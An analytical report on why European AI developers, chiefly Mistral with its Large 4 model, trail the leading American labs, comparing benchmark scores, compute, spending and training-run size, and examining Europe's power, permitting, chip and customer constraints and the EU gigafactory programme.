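# Why European AI developers trail the leading American labs, and what could change it

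## Who is competing, and how far behind Europe is

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable AI models. Their products are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, code and images and can then write text and code, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Europe, meaning here the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland, has no developer of frontier models. Its strongest contender is the French company Mistral, whose best model scores 26 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for the best American model.

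### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them. Before a big training run, a lab trains many small models to find out which data mixture, network design and settings work best, then extrapolates from those results to the full size. All of this takes compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. Research compute is the part used for experiments, trial runs and generating training data. It is easy to overlook because no product comes directly out of it, but a lab that is short of it has to guess at choices that a lab with more could test.

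Next comes the final training run, the one that produces the released model. It begins with pre-training: the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program nudges the parameters so that the next batch goes slightly better. Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is

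training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each token and D is the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens that makes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

Two labs can use the same number of FLOP and train models of different quality, because one has cleaner data or a better method. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiplying physical compute by compute efficiency gives effective compute. A lab that is twice as efficient as its rival gets from 10,000 chips what the rival gets from 20,000.

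The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks and comes to favour whatever worked (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The tasks are set in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. An environment might contain software with a bug and a set of checks that the repaired version must pass. Mistral credits three extra weeks of reinforcement learning with raising its newest model's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning alongside pre-training and alignment (training a model to do what people intend) as the work behind that model.

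Then the company deploys the model, which means running it on servers for customers. Deployment takes many more chips, but it brings in revenue and shows the developer where the model fails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private, so customers can use those models only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Mistral and several leading Chinese developers publish their flagship models this way.

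### The contestants

OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, exist mainly to build and sell frontier models. Google funds its models with its very large advertising and cloud business and designs its own AI chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi appear here mostly for comparison, because they make the strongest open-weight models and so are Mistral's nearest rivals.

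Mistral is nearly Europe's only competitor. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Smaller labs have chosen different goals. Pleias, also in Paris, trains small models on public-domain and openly licensed text. Among public projects, two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an openly documented model family that covers many languages, and the EU funds OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres that is developing open models for European languages. These efforts may well serve their purposes, but none is near the frontier. *AI power play*, by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, counts 40 American foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), 15 Chinese and three European, but does not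 give the period covered.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of Google's frontier research there, but it is not a European competitor in the sense that matters for dependence on the United States, because Europeans don't control it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own research group, in 2023. As the American parent, Google supplies the chips, owns the resulting models, decides who may use them and on what terms, and answers to American law. DeepMind does show that people working in Europe can build frontier models when they have the resources, which is some evidence against blaming Europe's lag on a shortage of talent.

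### Mistral Large 4 against the leaders

Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token because it is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised blocks and a routing step that picks a few of them each time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that 4 of the 128 blocks are picked, plus one that is always on, and that the active count is 52 billion if the input and output layers are included. Mistral's previous flagship, from December 2025, had 675 billion parameters and 41 billion active, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from all the major developers. Mistral trained the new model from scratch in its own European data centres, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips.

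Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, on which the preview scored 38, behind open-weight models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). That score is out of date because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index on 27 October with a harder version 5, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers. The preview dropped to 25 on the new scale while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French news summary. The released model, which had extra training, scores 26 on version 5.0.1, according to Maier.

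Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads that same version of the Intelligence Index with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is second with 62, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 65 | November 2026 |
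| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 62 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | 60 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 59 | November 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | October 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 36 | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek; Z.ai (China) | 32 | October 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 | November 2026 |

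(The October scores are on version 5 and not 5.0.1, which seems to make little difference: Opus 5.5 went from 58 to 59.)

A gap of 39 points does not convert into months or a simple ratio. Haiku 5.5, the small, cheap model in Anthropic's range, beats Mistral's flagship by ten points. Most of these scores come from the highest effort setting, at which a model works longest on each task, but longer running times don't fully explain the American lead. When Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at low effort, it still scored 35, at $0.98 a task against $10.04 at maximum effort. Mistral doesn't make up for its lower scores with low running costs, at least in the preview, which according to Nolan cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) calls running cost the model's biggest flaw.

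Mistral's strongest results are in coding. It commissioned a blind evaluation from the data company Surge AI, in which professional annotators rated code from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The preview of Mistral's model averaged 3.74, ahead of three Chinese open-weight models (3.40 to 3.60) and about half a point behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22), which was no longer Anthropic's newest Opus. When Mistral had graders compare the released model side by side with the newer Opus 5.5, they preferred Mistral's answer on 22% of prompts. The two findings are compatible, because a small but consistent difference in quality can produce a lopsided preference share, but the second makes it harder to argue that Mistral is close behind.

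Mistral also announced that the released model led all open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 41% to GLM-5.3's 40%. The comparison included only models whose weights were already public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased on 27 October, had scored 67% in Artificial Analysis's tests. Mistral's claim to outperform "any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe" has held up better, but, as Maier points out, it excludes Chinese models.

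The preview's strongest result is in cybersecurity, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In one test from Artificial Analysis's separate Cyber Index, the model has to recreate a real security flaw in an open-source program and then write a fix for it. Mistral's preview scored 82% on this test, the highest of any model, and Mistral said it ranked among the top five in the world on the index as a whole. Part of the reason, according to the same announcement, is that several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refuse the task and so earn almost no points. Their developers have trained them or added filters to refuse work that looks like hacking.

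American models clearly have the skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another security test. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026): Fable, which has strong security and biology safeguards and is available to everybody, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and qualify. A refusal is as bad as a failure for a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack, so Mistral has a real selling point there. But the 82% is much weaker evidence of who can build the most capable model. Rival open-weight models are a fairer comparison, and on the chart that Mistral published with the weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) both score higher than Mistral Large 4 (51%) on the Cyber Index. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, nonetheless called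 Mistral Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

### What the scores miss

The Intelligence Index consists mainly of text in English, and Artificial Analysis tests other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the EU, but this counts for little in the index. A single average also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that on a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A European model could in principle be much closer to the leading models in one field than its overall score suggests.

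Scores also depend on test conditions. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, Mistral reports 19.7% for its own model and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, which ran the benchmark with its own software, scored a version of that DeepSeek model at 28% and Opus 5.5 at 46%. Mistral's 19.7% is therefore not directly comparable with Opus 5.5's 46%.

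Benchmarks also stop measuring the best models' progress once those models score close to 100%, which makes weaker models seem to catch up. Developers can tune their models for public questions, deliberately or not. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the field is far better at raising scores than at designing meaningful tests for frontier models. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12, though no model had changed. The new version had harder tasks and more private ones, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed, but the older scores had probably made open-weight models, including Mistral's, look stronger than they were.

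The largest omission from these scores is the stronger models that the leading American labs have not released. A lab may test a new model for weeks or months before launch, use it in its own research, or hold it back because it is dangerous or too expensive to serve. Mistral also has work in progress, but it released a preview while training continued and published the improved weights three weeks later, which suggests that it keeps less in reserve. The real gap is therefore probably wider than 39 points, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

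### Three explanations and five strategies

One explanation for the gap is that American labs have more compute and more capital to buy it, so they can run more experiments, larger training runs and more reinforcement learning than anyone in Europe can afford. Another is that they get more out of each chip because they have algorithmic secrets, meaning undisclosed training methods, data recipes and engineering techniques. A third possible explanation is know-how, the skill that people and teams develop by building one model after another and that documents and code do not fully convey.

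Europeans have proposed or tried five strategies in response. The first is to copy the leaders by studying what is public and by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The second is to pool money and chips in a European frontier lab, perhaps using AI gigafactories (large AI data centres partly funded by an EU programme) or distributed training (training one model across data centres in different places). The third, Mistral's strategy, is to sell open-weight models together with infrastructure that the customer or a European operator controls. The fourth is to compete below the frontier, with smaller or specialised models for jobs that do not need the best model. The fifth is to accept dependence on American models for some time and bargain for secure access to them.

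## How large the compute gap is

Compute, and the capital to buy it, is the easiest of the three explanations to quantify. Europe is behind by a factor of about 10 at the level of continents, and by well over 100 at the level of companies or single data centres. The advantage also compounds, because a lab with more chips can serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips.

### Europe's share of the world's AI chips

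At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and the United States roughly 1.4 million, a ratio of 11 to 1, according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. *Europe 2031*, a June 2026 scenario about how the continent could slide into irrelevance, gives Europe 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States 80%, a ratio of 16 to 1.

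The ratios are fairly close, but the totals behind them differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than RAND's count for the United States. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at 10% to 15% of everything then operating, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million. A 5% share for Europe would be 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, five to seven times RAND's figure. RAND therefore seems to have missed a lot of capacity in both the United States and Europe. Its total of 123,000 for Europe is probably much too low, but its ratio of 11 to 1 is still usable if it missed about the same proportion in each.

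Estimates also differ because analysts disagree about whether an American cloud company's data centre in Sweden counts as European or American. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which sets out the numbers behind the scenario, counts all data centres located in Europe, whoever owns them. The scenario itself describes the 5% as compute that Europe controls, which overstates Europe's control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose world totals were the Europe 2031 team's starting point, treats the whole Western stock as American. It assigns 87% of 2026 compute to the United States, 11% to China and about 2% to everyone else, so by its figures the United States has more than 40 times as much compute as Europe.

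Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts of power. Power is a reasonable proxy for computing speed when comparing Europe with America, because their data centres use the same kinds of chips, but it overstates China's compute because Chinese chips do less work per watt. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured by power but only around 5% measured in H100-equivalents.

Measured by chip speed, Europe hosts roughly as much AI compute as China has, yet several Chinese labs have better models than Mistral. Both shares are rough estimates, but the comparison suggests that the quality of a continent's models depends more on who gets to use the chips than on its total compute.

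Older figures are less useful because the stock of chips grows so quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest AI clusters was doubling every nine months. In its March 2025 dataset, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China had 15%. A policy paper from geopolitique.eu (2025) put the American share at 70% and the European share at 4%. Apart from the AI Futures Project's, estimates of Europe's share have stayed around 4% to 5% while the number of chips has multiplied.

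None of these counts separates out the compute in Europe that serves American firms, but two clusters run by European companies allow a rough check. Deutsche Telekom and its subsidiary T-Systems have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (the specialised chips on which models train and run) in Munich, The Next Web (2026) reports, and Mistral trained Large 4 on another 3,800. One of these chips is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so the two clusters add up to nearly 35,000 H100-equivalents. That would be more than a quarter of RAND's total for Europe, but only 4% to 6% of the larger total implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Most likely, RAND counted mainly clusters of known size, and much of the compute it left out is at American cloud companies' European sites. If so, American companies run most of the AI compute in Europe, though they rent some of it to European customers.

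A European lab can rent chips, including chips outside Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced American labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Data centres at home have advantages such as legal control and security of supply, but a lab with enough money could rent a frontier-sized cluster abroad. The more direct comparison is therefore between companies' budgets.

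### What the labs use and what they spend

Epoch AI's estimates for the largest American developers cover all the compute they use, for research, training and serving customers. The last row of the table is calculated from Mistral's own GPU count and covers only the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4. Mistral may have other chips, in which case the table overstates the gap. But the American figures are almost a year older than Mistral's, which has the opposite effect.

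| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Mistral (Large 4 cluster, 2026) | about 9,500 | – |

OpenAI had about 180 times as much compute as that cluster, and Anthropic about 125 times. Even if Mistral's whole fleet were five times the size of the cluster, OpenAI would have had nearly 40 times as much. The Google and Meta ranges are wide because outsiders can't see how those companies divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Europe 2031 projects that all the AI data centres in Europe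 will together reach 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

Mistral's compute is growing almost as fast as the American labs', but from a base so small that the absolute gap widens every year. Mistral trained its previous flagship on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but performs about as many operations per second, so the speed of Mistral's training cluster roughly tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

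Anthropic's spending is the best documented, because the company had to publish its accounts as it prepares to sell shares. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even the richest labs are short of chips and pay a premium for them. Anthropic's costs in that quarter included $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity booked years ahead, according to the filing as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*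 (2026).

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In February it told investors that it expected to spend around $600 billion on compute over the coming years, and by July that projection had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's is a projection and Anthropic's consists of signed agreements. Either company could renegotiate if demand for AI disappoints.

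Mistral doesn't publish its compute spending, but the money it has raised roughly limits what it can spend. Its latest funding round raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Mistral, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). Anthropic spends €3 billion on compute in about five weeks. It raised $65 billion in a single round earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

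Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, will cost $58 billion once complete and provide 1.82 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 for each. At that price, Mistral's Large 4 cluster would cost roughly $300 million. If Mistral spent its whole €3 billion funding round on data centres, it could have about 110,000 H100-equivalents, almost twelve times as many as in that cluster. OpenAI was using about sixteen times that amount a year ago.

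American labs and the cloud companies that build for them both fund the American data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest American cloud companies will make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026. EuroHPC, the EU's main public programme for supercomputers, has roughly €10 billion from the Commission and member states for the seven years from 2021 to 2027. The comparison is uneven because private companies do most of the building in Europe too, but it shows how little public money on this scale can change.

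Good models bring in money that buys more compute, so spending figures alone don't prove that compute made the American models better. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Customers liked its models, and its quarterly revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That revenue now pays for chips on a scale that no investor would have funded three years ago. Some of today's compute gap is therefore a result of Anthropic's success as well as a cause of it.

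Among the big labs, those with the most compute don't always have the best models. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it now has the highest-scoring model. Meta had almost a million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI had more than 600,000, but neither is in the top three. Above a certain level, something other than the number of chips seems to decide who leads. But even the one with the least compute of the five big labs had about 65 times as much as Mistral's training cluster, so these labs give no reason to think that one of Mistral's size could reach the frontier.

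### The training run behind Mistral Large 4

How much computing went into Mistral Large 4 itself? Mistral hasn't given a total in FLOP, but multiplying four numbers gives an estimate:

training FLOP ≈ number of GPUs × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

The number of GPUs comes from Mistral, and Franzen rounds it to 4,000. Franzen also gives the duration as "roughly two months", taken here as 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds. The peak speed is that of a Grace Blackwell GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 bits of memory for each number.

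Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and runs stop when hardware fails. The 35% here is an assumption, and it may be generous for a mixture-of-experts model, whose chips have to exchange more data. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

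| Assumption changed | FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 4,000 GPUs | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 50% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Three more weeks on all the GPUs | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |

The three extra weeks cover the reinforcement learning Mistral did between the preview and the release. The estimate in that row is probably too high, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips less fully than pre-training.

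Lower precision makes the largest difference. A Blackwell GPU can do twice as many operations per second when each number takes 8 bits instead of 16, and about four times as many with 4 bits. Engineers have to keep the larger rounding errors from spoiling the training, and they usually leave the most sensitive parts of the calculation at 16 bits. Memory and network connections don't speed up as much as the arithmetic, so utilisation usually falls. An 8-bit run that reached 25% of the higher peak would total 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not 3.4 × 10²⁵.

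The 6 × N × D rule of thumb provides a check on these estimates. With 49 billion active parameters, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train on about 59 trillion tokens, which is already a lot by the standards of open-weight models, and the 8-bit row would imply twice as many. If Mistral used 30 trillion tokens, the run took only about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and utilisation was closer to 18%. A reasonable range is therefore 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lower half looks more likely.

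American labs were doing training runs of this size in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times the central estimate for Mistral. The first model Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025. If past trends continue, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

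Grok 4, the next model from the same company, now called SpaceXAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 30 times the central estimate for Mistral Large 4 and about 15 times the 8-bit estimate. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest runs of 2026 are above 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 60 times the central estimate for Mistral Large 4. This figure is an extrapolation because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their runs.

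The gap between final training runs is large, but smaller than the gap between the companies' total compute, because a lab also needs chips for experiments and for its customers. Methods have also improved greatly since GPT-4. Mistral Large 4 took about as much compute to train as GPT-4 but is a far better model, able to work as a coding agent in ways that GPT-4 could not. Most of that improvement comes from three and a half years of progress in data, model design and reinforcement learning, along with whatever Mistral learned from stronger models. A very large training run also doesn't guarantee the lead, as Grok 4 shows.

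Electricity use shows the physical difference most clearly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2's owner reported adding at least 220,000 GB300 chips, from the same Grace Blackwell family, and more than 400 megawatts of power. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding servers. At that rate, Mistral's 3,800 GPUs would draw about 7 megawatts.

The largest American site by power is the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 150 times as much as Mistral's cluster and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 comes second at 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first by computing capacity. SpaceXAI owns it, and Anthropic has rented capacity there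 since June. If its present chips deliver as much speed per megawatt as Epoch AI expects from the finished site, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Together, at 35% utilisation, they could repeat the computation of Mistral's two-month run in about half a day.

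## Why Europe builds computing capacity slowly

The main obstacles in Europe are getting enough electricity to one site and finding customers large enough to justify the investment. High electricity prices and scarce chips matter too, but less. The EU has responded with a programme to build up to seven AI gigafactories. If all seven were built at the minimum full size, they would need about 930 megawatts in total for computing, slightly less than Colossus 2 has today.

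### Power and permits

In August 2026 the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, announced a €5.6 billion data centre in north-eastern Germany. It should reach 240 megawatts by 2033 if the permits are granted, according to *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* (Hesse, 2026). Amazon announced its Indiana site in April 2024 and had more than 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment there two and a half years later. That is over four times the power in well under half the time, though Schwarz may be planning to add capacity only as demand grows, whereas Amazon was building for Anthropic, which takes all the compute it can get.

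The wait for a grid connection is often the longest part of a data-centre project. The network operator may have to build new high-voltage lines and substations first, and other projects are usually ahead in the queue. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that a connection took seven to ten years on average in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, Europe's main data-centre hubs. Waits are nearly as long in parts of the United States. Dominion Energy, the utility that supplies most of Northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, told developers in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years.

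American developers have more ways to avoid the queue. They can move to a state with spare capacity, or generate their own electricity from gas, as SpaceXAI did at its first Memphis data centre. Gas is less attractive in Europe, where companies pay four to five times as much for it, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele found that utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single site of several gigawatts. A developer can also apply in several countries at once. Using several sites helps with training only if a lab can spread one run over them. Europe 2031 suggests reusing old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland. Some of these sites already have gigawatt-scale connections.

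Small projects can move much faster. Deutsche Telekom opened its Munich data centre in February 2026 in a business park from the 1960s, and customers including Siemens and Daimler Trucks soon filled it. The company is now spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly.

A developer may also need planning permission, an environmental assessment and permits for water and backup generators, often from different authorities and under rules that vary by country. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend common, faster procedures and a list of pre-approved sites. Developers also face obstacles in America, where many towns imposed moratoria or building conditions after residents protested about data centres' use of electricity and water. The issue became central to the 2026 midterm elections.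 Germany's economics minister, Katherina Reiche, has warned against a similar backlash at home.

Electricity is expensive in Europe, but the price matters less than the wait. Draghi's report put European companies' electricity prices at two to three times American ones. A large gigafactory must have at least 150 megawatts of computing equipment. Suppose that it runs at full power all year and that American electricity costs €50 per megawatt-hour:

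150 MW × 8,760 hours × €50 ≈ €66 million a year

At European prices the electricity bill would be €130 million to €200 million a year. But the site costs €4 billion to €5 billion, or about €900 million a year if the owner writes it off over five years, so the higher electricity price adds only about 7% to 14% to the yearly cost. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) that the EU should concentrate gigafactories where clean power is cheapest. That would save money, but getting a site in 2028 is worth more to a lab than waiting until 2033 for one with cheaper power.

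### Chips

Europe's data centres depend on American chip designers, above all Nvidia. The digital-policy think tank Open Future points out in *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) that gigafactories will have to buy all their advanced processors from outside the EU, even though the Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for producing them. CEPS also worries about Nvidia's software, because engineers who build on CUDA, the company's proprietary programming tools, can find it hard to switch to another supplier's chips.

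American labs also depend on foreign factories, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that Nvidia and Google design. But they have an advantage over European buyers because they and their cloud partners place enormous orders years ahead. Together, the seven gigafactories would need at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chipmakers could supply that many, but according to Europe 2031 they are already producing as much as they can, so European buyers would have to outbid other customers or order early.

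Washington can also restrict chip exports. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips 17 of the EU's 27 members could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware for the gigafactories (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*). These letters are useful political signals, but they don't reserve any chips.

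### Customers and capital

The largest American cloud companies can spend $770 billion in a year partly because they are confident that the computing capacity they build will be used. They run their own AI services, already have millions of business customers and can pay for much of the construction out of profits. A European data centre developer usually has to borrow, and lenders want to see long contracts with reliable customers before construction starts.

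Europe has no cloud company as large as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that these three had 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers had about 15%. European data-centre operators therefore often lease new capacity to the three American companies, whose contracts bring a faster return, as Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The American company then decides who uses the chips, even if the building is in Europe and a European company owns it.

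Europe also lacks big AI labs that could sign such contracts. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments give its suppliers a reason to build, and Mistral can't commit to anything close to that amount. Europe's shortage of strong labs is therefore partly a cause of its shortage of compute, as well as a result of it.

### The gigafactory programme

The EU's main attempt to break this circle began in Paris in February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. A group of companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion was to come through InvestAI, a Commission initiative. The Commission later said that €20 billion would go to four or five gigafactories.

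In April 2025 the Commission published a plan for sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each and invited informal expressions of interest, which did not commit anyone to spending money. It received 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*.

The EU did not pass the necessary regulation until January 2026. It limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires national governments to at least match it. EuroHPC, which runs the programme, then planned the formal call "for February 2026 or later" (EuroHPC JU, *FAQs AI Gigafactories*), but governments had to make financial commitments first, and the call opened on 30 July. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites in two sizes. The requirements below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), except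 for the deadlines, which EuroHPC has since changed.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum computing power supply, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
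| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Eighteen EU countries signed the joint procurement agreement. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as participants for large sites. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in the competition for medium sites, and eight more countries are contributing to it.

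The Commission describes this as a €30 billion programme, with about €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU has committed €1 billion, all for the first phase, and national governments must add at least as much, so only about €2 billion, or 7% of the total, is certain. The other €8 billion of public money depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, and on further national contributions. Stan (2026) made the same point about the EU's share in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, published the day the call opened.

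Even €10 billion is a maximum. Because of the 17% limit, a large site could collect the full €1 billion of EU money only if it spent about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost "at least EUR 4–5 billion".

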